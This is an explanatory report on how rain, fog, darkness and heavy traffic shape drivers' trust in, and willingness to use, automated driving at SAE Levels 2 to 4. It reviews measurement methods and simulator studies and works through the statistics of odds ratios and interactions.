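# How rain, darkness and heavy traffic affect drivers' acceptance of automated driving

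## What it means for a driver to accept automation, and why road conditions matter

In automated driving, the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself over a sustained stretch of road, with or without a person watching. In a private car, the driver usually decides when to switch this mode on and when to take back control. Acceptance is the driver's willingness to use the mode after some experience of it, and it can change from trip to trip with the weather, light and traffic.

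A driver on a motorway on a dry afternoon, with little traffic and clear lane markings, may switch on the automated mode without much thought. The choice is harder when she drives home along the same road at night, in rain and heavy traffic. The car's cameras may lose lane markings that she can hardly see herself. She has less room to correct the car's mistakes, and if it returns control to her, it does so when driving is already difficult. But driving by hand is also harder work, and the automated mode might spare her some of it. It is not obvious whether she should want automation more or less than she did in the afternoon. Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, searched the literature and found few studies of how the setting of a drive changes people's trust in the automation.

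### What each level asks of the driver

How much a driver gives up by turning on automation depends on the kind of system in the car. In *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), SAE International, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (all driving, everywhere). Levels 2, 3 and 4 are the ones that matter to a driver deciding whether to hand over.

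At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but it can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road. The driver has to watch the road throughout and deal with the rest. On the wet night, she would do less steering and pedal work but would have to watch just as closely.

At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions. The driver may look away and read, but must be able to take over when the car alerts them. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which a person can notice without listening for it. In *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023) call this kind of driver a "drivenger", someone who alternates between driver and passenger. They note that Level 3 cars have been available in Germany since May 2022.

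At Level 4 the car needs no human driver, as long as it stays within set limits. A person in the driving seat is a passenger while the mode is on. If the motorway ends and that person is asleep, the car brings itself to a safe stop. Waymo's driverless taxis are a current example, and *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation* (Božović, 2026) uses them as the reference point for the level.

The levels describe the role designers expect the person to play, whatever the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road in a Level 2 car still has the driver's role but is neglecting it.

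Engineers call the "set limits" the operational design domain, and this report calls them the operating limits. They are the roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic for which the maker designed the system. SAE International describes one system designed only for motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather with good lane markings, and another designed for a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The limits usually reflect what the technology can do, though a maker may set them more narrowly for commercial reasons. All the conditions must be met at the same time, so a system that can handle darkness and dense traffic is still outside its limits if it cannot handle the rain.

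Another reason rain affects the levels differently is that makers design Level 3 and Level 4 systems to monitor their own limits and to prevent anyone from switching them on outside those limits. SAE International does not expect this of Level 2 systems, so a driver who can switch one on in a downpour still has to judge whether the maker meant it for such conditions. A Level 3 car may continue through a short stretch of faded lane markings and request a takeover only when a longer stretch follows, so a driver who hands over control in drizzle may have to take it back in much worse conditions.

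### Acceptance, trust and related terms

Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2023), in *Instrument for the assessment of road user automated vehicle acceptance*, adopt an older distinction between acceptability, which is people's judgement of something before they experience it, and acceptance, which they form afterwards. Researchers commonly use "acceptance" for both. The difference matters a good deal for bad weather, because a person who has never sat in an automated car in heavy rain can only imagine it, so her answer to a questionnaire measures acceptability.

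Acceptance also depends on two choices drivers make in the moment. Willingness to engage is how ready a driver is to switch on automation while driving manually. Willingness to resume control is how ready a driver is to take the wheel back while the car is driving. The two may not always match, since someone who would never switch automation on in rain may well leave it on when rain begins.

Perceived safety is how safe the situation feels. Nordhoff and colleagues distinguish it from objective safety, which researchers assess with measures such as crashes per distance driven.

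Most researchers borrow Lee and See's (2004) definition of trust as an attitude, the belief that something will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, narrow this to a road user's own judgement of how safely the car can drive. An observer cannot see trust directly, only reliance, meaning whether the driver uses the system and how closely she watches it. Walker and colleagues also argue that more trust is not always better, and that drivers should instead have calibrated trust, which rises and falls with what the system can do in the situation at hand.

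Comfort is broader than trust or perceived safety. Nordhoff and colleagues cite a framework in which both contribute to comfort, along with the car's motion, its ease of use and the chance to do something else on the way. Delmas and colleagues draw on a model of manual driving in which a driver feels comfortable while four things stay within bounds: the safety margins around the car, the smoothness of the ride, conformity with rules and other drivers' behaviour, and progress towards the destination. Rain would mostly reduce the safety margins and congestion would mostly slow progress, so two drivers can be equally uncomfortable for different reasons.

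These attitudes can conflict in a single person. Suppose the driver on the wet night is exhausted. She switches on the automated mode because she would otherwise have to drive home herself, but she does not much trust it in the rain and feels tense the whole way. A researcher who logged her use of the system would record acceptance, while one who asked about trust, comfort or perceived safety would record something closer to rejection. Survey data can show a similar split. Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, asked 202 people to rate examples of automated driving behaviour, car interiors and screen designs. When people found a design more typical of its style, they had a stronger intention to use such a car but did not trust it more.

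### Two accounts of why conditions should matter

In 2015 Hoff and Bashir reviewed 127 studies of people working with many kinds of automated systems, and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust applies to a particular moment. Learned trust comes from what the person has heard about the system and from using it.

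Weather and traffic act on the situational layer. Hoff and Bashir list general outside influences on this layer, such as task difficulty, workload and perceived risk. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Drivers' Trust in Automated Driving Systems*, adapt these to driving as weather, traffic and the complexity of the road. The driver's self-confidence, mood and ability to pay attention are the layer's internal influences, and a long wet drive can wear down all of them.

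Walker and colleagues find the boundary between the situational and learned layers too blurred to be useful. A driver's trust on her tenth wet night is partly a response to that night and partly a result of what she learned on the other nine. They prefer to separate the expectations a driver brings to a system from how she calibrates her trust as she uses it, and they measure experience more by the range of situations she has met than by distance driven. Their main illustration is a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people drove a set route ten times with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead. Trust climbed steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. But limitations that drivers had only read about, and never met on the road, dropped out of their understanding of the system. So a driver whose trips have all been dry may trust her car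 a great deal but have very little basis for trusting it in rain.

The other account, the psychologist Ray Fuller's task-capability model, was developed for manual driving. In this model, the demand of the driving task rises with speed, other road users and bad weather. The driver's capability depends on her reactions, training and experience, and is reduced by tiredness, emotion or alcohol. When demand exceeds capability, she loses control, and only luck or someone else's quick reaction prevents a crash. How difficult the driving feels depends on the gap between demand and capability, and Fuller proposed that drivers try to keep that difficulty within a range that suits them, mainly by changing speed. He also found that people's ratings of how risky a situation felt followed their ratings of difficulty almost perfectly, but not their estimates of the chance of a crash. If that holds in an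 automated car, how unsafe people feel on a wet night may depend more on how hard the driving looks than on how likely a collision is.

Delmas and colleagues apply the model to Level 3 automation, counting rain and congestion as part of the demand on the driver. Handing control to the car relieves the driver of that demand for a while, but a takeover can bring it all back at once. They argue that the car should drive in a way that leaves the driver with a manageable task.

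### Wanting help or wanting the wheel

Both accounts imply that the wet night will change the driver's choice. Neither settles the direction.

If rain and traffic push the demands of driving close to the limit of what a driver can handle, she can slow down, concentrate harder, or let an automated mode take over part of the task. By this reasoning, she should want automation most when driving is hardest, and some evidence supports this. Nordhoff and colleagues cite a survey in which travelling in darkness was associated with expecting to travel more in an automated car. They also cite an earlier study of their own in which drivers of partially automated cars reported using the automation when tired and in bad weather. Both findings rely on self-reports.

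The same rain also makes the driver think that the car is more likely to make a mistake and that a mistake would be more serious. Her situational trust falls, and she wants to take the wheel. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when 26 people rode through six drives in a simulated Level 3 car. As the road became more complex, trust fell (a correlation of -0.687) and heart rate rose (0.639). The drives differed in features such as sharp curves, tunnels and vehicles cutting in, but not in weather. The researchers also ranked the drives by the participants' own complexity scores, so people who felt uneasy on a drive may have both rated it as more complex and reported less trust in the car.

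Rain makes driving harder for both the driver and the car, so which of the two predictions holds should depend on which of them she thinks it has impaired more. She should hand over control if she thinks darkness has taken away most of her own vision but little of the car's, and keep driving if she suspects that spray has blinded the sensors. Mishler makes this argument about night driving, where poor visibility might lower trust in general but the car's extra sensors might make it seem the better driver. In the experiment that followed, 122 students completed seven simulated drives, either by day or by night, and trust did not differ between the two groups. However, the students did not find the night drives any harder, so the experiment largely failed to test the prediction. According to *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of research on explanations for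 what automated cars do, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues found that low visibility in fog had no significant effect on drivers' trust either.

Mishler also raises the possibility that a mistake on a clear afternoon might damage trust more than the same mistake on a wet night. In earlier laboratory work away from the road, people lost more trust in an automated aid when it failed at something they found easy than when it failed at something they found hard.

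The level of automation should matter too. At Level 4 the driver's own ability is irrelevant to the comparison, because she doesn't need to drive. At Level 2 she still has to watch the road, which is much of what makes driving hard in rain and darkness, so automation should help her only a little. Yet the drivers who told Nordhoff and colleagues about bad weather had partially automated cars. Perhaps they value relief from steering more than the theory implies, or perhaps they watch the road less closely than they should. Critics of Fuller's model have long said that it describes driving better than it predicts it. The criticism has some force here, because the model is consistent with either choice on the wet night.

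### Can the car cope, does the driver want it, should anyone offer it?

Whether the system can cope with a wet night is an engineering question, answered by its operating limits and its record within them. The driver's wish to use it is a separate matter, since she may overestimate or underestimate the car. A manufacturer or regulator decides whether to offer her the mode, and that decision does not follow from either the system's ability or her wish to use it.

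Drivers sometimes have good reason to reject automation, yet Walker and colleagues complain that some researchers still aim for the greatest possible trust regardless of the technology. If rain has taken the car outside its limits, a driver is right to refuse the automated mode, and persuading her to use it would put her in danger. She would be better off accepting it when the car is well within its limits and she is too tired to drive as well as it can.

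The driver's ability to take over also matters. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) distinguishes between trust, the intention to delegate, actual use and understanding of a system's limits, and separates all of these from readiness to drive. A person can willingly delegate while unable to resume control, or distrust the automation while able to step in. Even when a Level 3 car is coping with the rain and the driver is happy to let it drive, automation may be a poor option if she is about to fall asleep.

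## How to measure acceptance in a given road condition

A researcher who wants to know whether a driver would hand over control on a wet night has to choose what to ask or observe, where to do it, and what to compare the result with. Differences in these choices alone can lead to conflicting results from two studies of the same kind of rain.

### What to ask or observe

A general questionnaire is the simplest measure. Researchers mostly measure trust with a twelve-statement scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), a study of drivers' first contact with released automated cars in real traffic, used a German version. The drivers also answered 26 items on acceptance, including anxiety, perceived safety and the intention to use the car.

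Questionnaires like these record a person's overall opinion, and other researchers can reuse them and compare results. But each answer combines all weather conditions. In Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues' *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, drivers scored 4.22 out of 5 for feeling safe "most of the time". Someone who feels safe except when it rains could agree with that. Adding an item on weather helps only a little. The newer acceptance questionnaire from Nordhoff and colleagues has one on using automation in adverse weather, which one respondent may take to mean drizzle and another a blizzard.

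There is also some doubt about what the twelve-statement scale measures. Seven of the statements express trust and five express distrust, and its makers treated the two as opposites on a single scale. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people a video of an automated car and another of a chatbot, one performing well and the other badly. A single score fitted their ratings poorly, and separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better. Walker and colleagues suggest this may be because people respond differently to negatively worded statements, whatever the topic. Researchers can report both scores without asking any more questions, and doing so could be useful because rain might well make a driver warier without reducing her confidence in the car.

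The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving asks about one moment instead. Holthausen (2020), in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, developed it because Hoff and Bashir's layers of trust respond to different influences and so call for separate measures. People rate six statements from 1 to 7, usually straight after a drive or a video. In slightly simplified wording, they are:

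1. I trust the automation in this situation.
2. I would have driven better than the car here.
3. The car drives well enough here for me to do something else.
4. The situation was risky.
5. The car made an unsafe judgement.
6. The car reacted appropriately to its surroundings.

Agreeing with statements 2, 4 and 5 indicates lower trust, so researchers need to reverse those answers before averaging. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, changed "unsafe" to "safe" in statement 5, so agreeing with their version indicates higher trust. Anyone comparing averages between studies needs to check the wording.

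Statement 2 is useful for bad weather because the driver compares herself with the car, and her choice in rain may depend on that comparison. Statement 4 is harder to interpret because it is about the road, not the car. If rain makes the road seem three points riskier and changes no other answer, the average drops by half a point, which looks like a loss of trust. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), a study of errors in automated cars' explanations, adapted single questions from the scale, such as whether the person would rather rely on the car or take control, and measured separately how harmful and how difficult the situation was.

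Holthausen found that situational trust could be separated from general trust. In the data from Scharowski and colleagues, however, the two correlated at 0.85, high enough to question whether the second scale adds much. That figure may not apply to weather, because people filled in both scales about the same short video, and half the videos showed a system failing, which would affect scores on both scales. Rain with no failure is a subtler change, and a general scale may miss it.

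A score given after the drive also depends on memory, and a fifteen-minute drive can include both a downpour and a dry stretch. Ratings during the drive avoid both problems. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (*How Can I Trust You?*, 2025) asked drivers over an intercom, eight times per drive, how much they trusted the system at that moment. Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (*TRUCE-AV*, 2025) collected trust votes on a console while the car kept moving, and had people press a lever harder as they grew less comfortable. But repeated questions have to be short, and Walker and colleagues recommend one-item measures of trust only when there is no alternative. Asking may also prompt a doubt the driver would not otherwise have had.

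Some researchers hope to measure acceptance without asking people about it. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) filmed people's faces as a simulated car braked late for a pedestrian. Of the 24 people whose faces the software could analyse, 15 showed no reaction, and eight of the other nine looked happy. The same people also rated their comfort by turning a knob, and those ratings fell sharply.

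Asking drivers how willing they are to engage the automation or resume control gets closer to their actual decision than a trust scale does, because a driver can trust the car and still prefer to drive. In *A Path towards Sustainable Vehicle Automation*, for example, Tomasevic, Young and colleagues (2022) froze the simulator for ten seconds at a time to ask these questions. The weakness of such questions is that drivers don't have to act on their answers.

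*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) found that takeover choices and trust ratings can diverge. The researchers paused videos of a Level 3 car before a hazard and asked 42 students whether they would like to take over. Each student had already seen ten videos in which the car either always coped or always failed. The students' trust ratings soon followed the car's current accuracy whichever set they had seen, but their takeover choices still reflected the first ten videos.

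Recording when drivers switch the mode on or off measures what they do rather than what they say they would do, but it doesn't show why. The survey *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* offered several possible reasons for switching off, including lack of trust, sleepiness, boredom and the fun of driving. Of these, only lack of trust is clearly a rejection of the system. If the system won't engage in heavy rain, the log also reflects the maker's decision rather than the driver's.

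### Where to do it

An imagined scenario is cheap, and a survey can put the same wet night to thousands of people, but their answers measure only acceptability.

Video shows every participant the same event and can produce a real sense of risk. In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, people rated the risk at 39 out of 100 when the automated car drove safely and 89 when it seemed not to slow for a pedestrian. But the clips are short (about 26 seconds on average in the study by Ayoub and colleagues), and viewers can't take the wheel.

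A simulator gives participants a steering wheel and lets the researcher repeat the same shower for each of them, but it mostly reproduces only how rain looks. On a real wet road, the tyres grip less, braking takes longer and the car may twitch as it crosses standing water. Software can model the longer braking distance, but a stationary simulator cannot make the driver feel the car slip. An ordinary screen is also far dimmer than oncoming headlights, so it cannot dazzle the driver with their reflection from wet asphalt. Driving in simulated darkness or rain may therefore be much easier than driving in the real conditions, as the students in Mishler's study suggested when they found the night drives no harder than the daytime ones.

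Participants in a driving simulator cannot get hurt. Walker and colleagues note that even mid-level simulators give people a strong sense of presence, but trust involves vulnerability, and a simulator removes most of it. Ebinger and colleagues tried to restore some of that vulnerability by telling participants that half their payment depended on how the high-risk drive went (everyone received the full amount), but the risk of losing money is a weak substitute for the risk of a crash. People may therefore accept automation more readily in simulated rain than in real rain.

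The automation in a simulator also usually has an unfair advantage, because the program that draws the rain has the position of every lane and vehicle. The rain does not impair the car's sensors unless someone programs it to. Participants can learn quickly that nothing will go wrong. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour in Level 3 Automated Vehicles*, by Large, Burnett and colleagues, 49 drivers made a commute-style journey on five consecutive days and handed over control from the outset whenever they could. In *Under pressure*, another simulator study, no driver took back control when nothing failed, but six did after a silent failure of the turn signals and nine did after an explicit failure.

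If all participants hand control to the car and none take it back, rain can make little difference to measured acceptance. A finding that rain has no effect may then mean only that people do not mind rain when the automation drives perfectly. van Elburg and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling participants, falsely, that the car might now hit a pedestrian. The warning kept them engaged, but one participant said it made an identical drive feel more aggressive.

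Studies on real roads include the danger, the glare and the car's own difficulties, but researchers have less control because they can't give every participant the same rain. Drivers also choose when to use the system. In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving*, an on-road study, drivers said they limited their use in heavy traffic and on curvy or hilly roads. If they also do so in rain, the logged use in rain will come mainly from the drivers who trust the system most, and the data will understate how much rain discourages use. Walker and colleagues see a place for both test tracks, where researchers have more control, and field trials, which are closer to ordinary driving.

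### What to compare

The simplest design changes one condition at a time. Each person drives once in clear daylight and once in rain, with the same road, traffic and automation, and the difference between their answers about acceptance is the effect of rain. Adding a drive in darkness and another in heavy traffic would measure those effects too, but it would not show what happens when all three conditions occur together, because nobody drives in all three at once.

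To see whether one condition changes the effect of another, researchers test every combination, such as the eight formed by rain or dry weather, day or night, and light or heavy traffic. Van Elburg and colleagues used this design with two driving styles, each with and without a crossing pedestrian. The pedestrian made no significant difference when the car drove calmly, but doubled the loss of comfort when it drove dynamically. Testing only the calm style would have missed this effect.

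Eight drives take a long time, and participants' responses change along the way. Trust usually grows as people get used to a system, but it can also fall and recover within a session. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) found that malfunctions and takeovers lowered trust until error-free driving restored it. Surprise also fades with repetition. Of the nine people whose faces reacted in the study by van Elburg and colleagues, only one reacted as strongly the second time. Researchers usually address these effects by varying the order, so that half the participants experience the rain first. Ebinger and colleagues always put the low-risk drive before the high-risk one, so practice, tiredness or boredom may explain some of the difference between the two.

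Longer sessions also give more participants motion sickness. This can force some to stop early, as happened in a study by Haselberger and colleagues, and those who remain may not be typical. If the people who tolerate stop-and-go traffic worst drop out, the remaining ratings will make automation in traffic look more acceptable than it is. Bhalla and colleagues checked for motion sickness using a scale from 0 (no problems) to 10 (vomiting). The average was about 1 after each drive, and they excluded nobody.

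A more common fault is changing several things at once. Ebinger and colleagues designed a high-risk drive with heavy rain, poor visibility, money at stake and a car that swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. Drivers trusted the system less, watched the road more and took over more often than on the sunny drive. This is good evidence about risk, which the researchers were studying, but nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to rain. Bhalla and colleagues paired heavy rain with fog. Ayoub and colleagues added fog and snow to the videos in which the car failed, though they also put bad weather into three of the successful ones so that viewers could not identify the failures from the weather alone.

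Rain tends to reduce both visibility and the reliability of automation, so a study that varies all three together can be realistic. If researchers want to know how drivers react to a rainy trip as a whole, they should let the car perform as badly in rain as real cars do. Measuring the effect of rain by itself requires a car that makes the same mistakes in wet and dry weather. A crossed design, which tests a reliable and an unreliable car in each kind of weather, can answer both questions.

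The timing of ratings can make road conditions just as hard to compare. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study with daytime and after-dark drives, collected trust ratings once before the first drive and once after the last. That suits a study of hazard perception, but the ratings cannot separate the effects of darkness and daylight on trust.

### Turning an odds ratio into percentages

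Studies that use a yes-or-no question, such as whether a driver would switch on automated driving, often report an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who say yes for each one who says no. If 80% of drivers are willing in dry weather, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. An odds ratio of 0.5 for rain halves the odds to 2, so two out of three drivers, or 67%, are willing in rain.

So an odds ratio of 0.5 does not mean that half as many people are willing. That would be 40%, and would take an odds ratio of about 0.17. The same ratio also means different things from different starting points:

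| Willing when dry | Odds when dry | Odds in rain (ratio 0.5) | Willing in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 | 90% |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 11% |

An odds ratio without a starting percentage is therefore of little use to someone deciding whether to offer the mode.

Odds ratios can also mislead when conditions combine. Even if a study finds no interaction between rain and darkness, rain may lower the percentage of willing drivers more at night than by day. Suppose darkness, like rain, has an odds ratio of 0.5, and 80% of drivers are willing on a dry day. With no interaction, the odds halve twice, from 4 to 1, so 50% are willing on a wet night. Rain then lowers the share by 13 percentage points by day (from 80% to 67%) but by 17 at night (from 67% to 50%).

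### Why interactions need so many people

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns N people to four equal groups: dry with light traffic, wet with light traffic, dry with heavy traffic, and wet with heavy traffic. Each person rates their willingness once, and the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of σ.

The main effect of rain is the average of the two wet groups minus the average of the two dry groups. Each pair of groups contains N/2 people, so each average has a variance of σ² ÷ (N/2), or 2σ²/N. The variance of the difference is the sum of these two variances, or 4σ²/N. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the result, is the square root of that, or 2σ/√N.

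The interaction is the effect of rain in heavy traffic minus its effect in light traffic. This calculation uses four group averages, each from N/4 people and with a variance of 4σ²/N. The variances add up to 16σ²/N, so the standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large as before.

If rain lowers willingness by 0.75 points in light traffic and 1.25 in heavy traffic, the main effect is 1 point and the interaction is 0.5, half as large. Power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists, depends on the size of the effect divided by its standard error. The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's, so its ratio is a quarter of the main effect's. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people, detecting the interaction with the same power as the main effect takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

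At the usual targets of 80% power and a 5% significance level, a study needs about 126 people to detect a main effect of half a standard deviation, and about 2,000 to detect an interaction half that size.

Some interactions are easier to detect. If rain matters only in heavy traffic, the interaction is twice the main effect, and detecting either takes the same number of people. Studies can also need far fewer people if each person drives in every condition, because stable differences between people then cancel out. Bhalla and colleagues calculated that 27 to 34 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized difference this way. Detecting a modest interaction would still take many more, so a simulator study with 40 people that reports no interaction between rain and traffic may have been too small to find one.

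### A checklist for judging a study

- **Measure:** Did the researchers record an opinion, a stated choice or an action, and did it concern this road condition or driving in general?
- **Experience:** Had participants used automation in the condition, or did they have to imagine it?
- **Realism:** Did participants find the wet or dark drive harder, and did they have anything to lose?
- **Reliability:** Could the car make mistakes, and did it make them equally often in good and bad conditions?
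- **Bundling:** What else changed along with the rain, darkness or traffic?
- **Order and drop-out:** Did the order of drives vary, and who left early?
- **Size of effect:** If the result is an odds ratio, what percentage were willing to begin with?
- **Interactions:** If the researchers found none, was the study large enough to detect one that would matter?

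## Rain, fog and darkness

Rain and fog can make drivers much less willing to hand over control to an automated car. Their trust in the system seems to fall less, and in some experiments it does not measurably fall, so the apparent effect of bad weather depends partly on whether researchers ask about willingness or trust. There is too little evidence to say how darkness affects drivers' acceptance.

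### Willingness in rain and fog

Tomasevic and colleagues asked drivers about handing control to the car while they were still looking at the weather. The 40 participants, aged 18 to 79, sat in a stationary simulator of a Level 3 car. Most had never experienced that level of automation. The researchers told them that the system could handle everything they would meet, but that they should stay alert in case it signalled them to take over.

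Each participant travelled a town road with a 50 km/h limit and a country highway with a 90 km/h limit, once driving manually and once with the car driving. Every trip took about seven minutes and included the same five events: open road, a vehicle ahead at a time headway of 1.5 seconds, a junction without signals, an oncoming car signalling to overtake, and a stretch of rain and fog. The simulator paused for questions during each event. In manual drives, participants rated their willingness to engage the automation from 1 (very unwilling) to 4 (very willing). In automated drives, they rated their willingness to resume control on the same scale. In both, they also rated how safe the situation felt, from 1 to 100.

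| Event | Willingness to engage | Odds ratio | Willingness to resume control | Odds ratio | Change in perceived safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 3.16 | 1 | 1.98 | 1 | 0 |
| Vehicle ahead | 2.56 | 0.44 | 2.24 | 2.09 | −14 |
| Junction | 2.35 | 0.29 | 2.70 | 5.11 | −20 |
| Rain and fog | 2.29 | 0.25 | 2.96 | 6.23 | −40 |
| Oncoming car | 1.99 | 0.15 | 2.88 | 9.36 | −32 |

The odds ratio for engaging the system in rain and fog was 0.246, with a 95% interval from 0.130 to 0.467. If 80% of drivers were willing to engage it on the open road, about 50% would be willing in rain and fog, with an interval from 34% to 65%. Even a fall to 65% would be substantial, because the drivers had just heard that the system could cope with these conditions.

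The odds of being willing to resume control were six times as high in rain and fog as on the open road (interval 3.38 to 11.49). If 20% of drivers were willing to take the wheel back on the open road, about 61% would be willing in rain and fog. The two ratings moved in opposite directions, which is consistent with people preferring to drive. Willingness alone would not show that preference, since a relaxed passenger might be happy either way.

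Rain and fog always occurred together, so their separate effects are unknown. The simulated road was not slippery, so this was mainly a test of poor visibility. Tomasevic and colleagues suggest that uncertainty makes drivers less willing to use automation. Drivers preferred manual control most strongly in fog, where they cannot see beyond a certain distance, and when meeting an oncoming driver, whose intentions they cannot know. With a vehicle ahead or at a junction, they can see most of what they need to judge the situation.

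### An unsafe road in either mode

Rain and fog also lowered perceived safety more than any other event. In the researchers' model, perceived safety fell by about 40 points when participants drove and 39 when the car did, a difference well within chance. Even so, participants preferred to drive themselves in the fog.

A vehicle close ahead lowered perceived safety by 14 points in manual driving but only 3 in automated driving, so the safety rating could detect a difference between the two modes. If automation had made the fog feel much safer or more dangerous, the ratings would probably have shown that too.

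The preference for manual control must therefore have some cause other than a feeling that the automated drive was more dangerous. Drivers may value being able to act. A person driving in fog can slow down as soon as she feels uneasy, whereas a passenger has to accept the car's speed. Habit may also explain the preference. Tomasevic and colleagues point out that most participants were new to automation and may have preferred what they knew, so the results apply best to the period when Level 3 cars first reach ordinary drivers.

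A third possibility is that people expected automated driving in fog to feel worse than it did. People driving manually rated the safety of their current drive and could only imagine how an automated one would feel. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because people already using automation in the fog also wanted to drive manually.

Across the events as a whole, people tended to want to drive when they felt unsafe. In the automated drives, people who were very willing to resume control rated the situation 43 points less safe than people who were very unwilling. This counts against the idea that drivers will want the most help when driving is hardest, because harder conditions made them want to drive themselves, at least in this simulator.

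### Does watching the car cope change people's minds?

Tomasevic and colleagues contradict themselves about whether driving through rain and fog in automated mode made drivers less keen to take over, as it should have if they simply needed to see the car cope. In their results section, they write that it increased the preference for manual control. In their discussion, they write that it reduced that preference, and conclude that most participants had accepted that the system could handle the conditions.

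To compare the two modes, the researchers combined both willingness ratings into a single preference score, running from strongly manual to strongly automated. For example, drivers counted as strongly preferring manual control if they were very unwilling to engage the automation or very willing to resume manual control. For rain and fog, the odds ratio comparing automated with manual drives was 0.530 (interval 0.424 to 0.662), which supports the results section.

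Rain and fog clearly shifted drivers' preference towards manual control, with a ratio of 0.247 compared with open road (a ratio below 1 means a shift towards manual control). Experiencing the weather under automation strengthened the wish to drive manually. If half of drivers preferred automation after driving through fog themselves, only about 35% would prefer it after the car had driven them through it.

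The average ratings lead to the same conclusion. Subtracting the 2.96 for resuming control from 5 gives a rating of 2.04 for leaving the automation on, which is lower than the 2.29 for switching it on during a manual drive. The discussion section also reverses the result for the oncoming car. The ratio in that case was 2.213, so people favoured automation more when the car was already driving itself.

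On the two willingness questions, answering "willing" counts as preferring automation when the person is driving and manual control when the car is driving. A habit of answering "willing" to everything would therefore pull the ratio below 1 for every event. The ratios for the vehicle ahead, the junction and the oncoming car were all above 1, so this habit may account for some of the fog result but probably not all of it.

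The mistake matters in practice because Tomasevic and colleagues use the fog result to argue for training and exposure. Exposure may well help over weeks of driving, but a single foggy stretch seems to have had the opposite effect, even though the car handled it perfectly.

The car's driving style may be part of the reason. It kept the same speed through the fog because the researchers assumed that a real automated car would have sensors, such as thermal cameras, that could detect things further away than a person could see. Participants could not see what the car supposedly detected, so a driver who would have slowed down could easily have thought the car was reckless. Tomasevic and colleagues offer this explanation for the oncoming car, but it fits the fog better. Haselberger and colleagues studied driving style in rain more directly.

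### Trust can hold up when willingness falls

In *How internal and external risks affect the relationships between trust and driver*, Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested fog separately from the car's reliability. In their simulator, 37 licensed drivers used both a reliable and an unreliable system in high and low visibility. Low reliability reduced trust, but low visibility had no significant effect on it.

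These drivers' task was quite different from any in the Monash University simulator that Tomasevic and colleagues used. *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Petersen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes what appears to be an early stage of the same experiment. The car kept its speed and stayed in its lane on a highway where stopped vehicles occasionally appeared ahead. Fog reduced visibility from more than 1,000 feet to about 500. The car could brake in an emergency but could not steer around an obstacle, so a voice announced each stopped vehicle and said whether the driver should take control. In the unreliable drives, 30% of the warnings were false alarms.

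Meanwhile, the driver searched a touchscreen for a letter Q hidden among Os. The driver earned one point for each Q found and lost 25 for each collision or emergency stop. The highest scorers were to receive a cash bonus.

Several features of Petersen and colleagues' experiment would make fog matter less. The fog hid stopped vehicles, but the car warned drivers about them at about the moment they came into view, so drivers did not have to look for them unaided. Leaving the automation on also freed drivers to earn points. Tomasevic and colleagues gave their participants no warnings and no incentive to let the car drive. Petersen and colleagues' drivers also had to steer around any vehicle in their lane, so they never had to rely on the car to deal entirely with the hazards hidden by the fog.

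The two studies also asked different questions. After each drive of about ten minutes, Petersen and colleagues asked how competent, predictable, consistent and dependable the system had been, and how well it had done the job it was designed for. Fog would not necessarily change the answers to these questions. Tomasevic and colleagues asked people who were looking at the fog who they wanted to drive next. The two results are compatible, because a driver could rate the system highly for its warnings and still want to drive when she cannot see.

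Fog may also have changed how closely drivers watched the road. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues found that drivers with more trust in the system generally watched the road less, and that low visibility weakened this connection. In fog, even trusting drivers seem to have watched the road more closely than their trust would predict, which measuring trust alone would not have shown.

The experiment had only 37 participants, so it could have missed a small effect of fog on trust. Petersen and colleagues had thought fog might even increase trust, because people who feel vulnerable may rely more on whatever help they have. In their early results, from 27 drivers, visibility made only a minor difference.

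Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2019), in *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving*, compared rain with sunshine in a simulator that tilted and turned. Nineteen students each completed 16 three-minute drives, half of them in rain that limited visibility to 240 metres. During each drive, they used buttons on the steering wheel to raise or lower a trust score between 1 and 5. Average trust was 3.13 in rain and 3.47 in sunshine, a difference the researchers report as not significant (p = 0.26).

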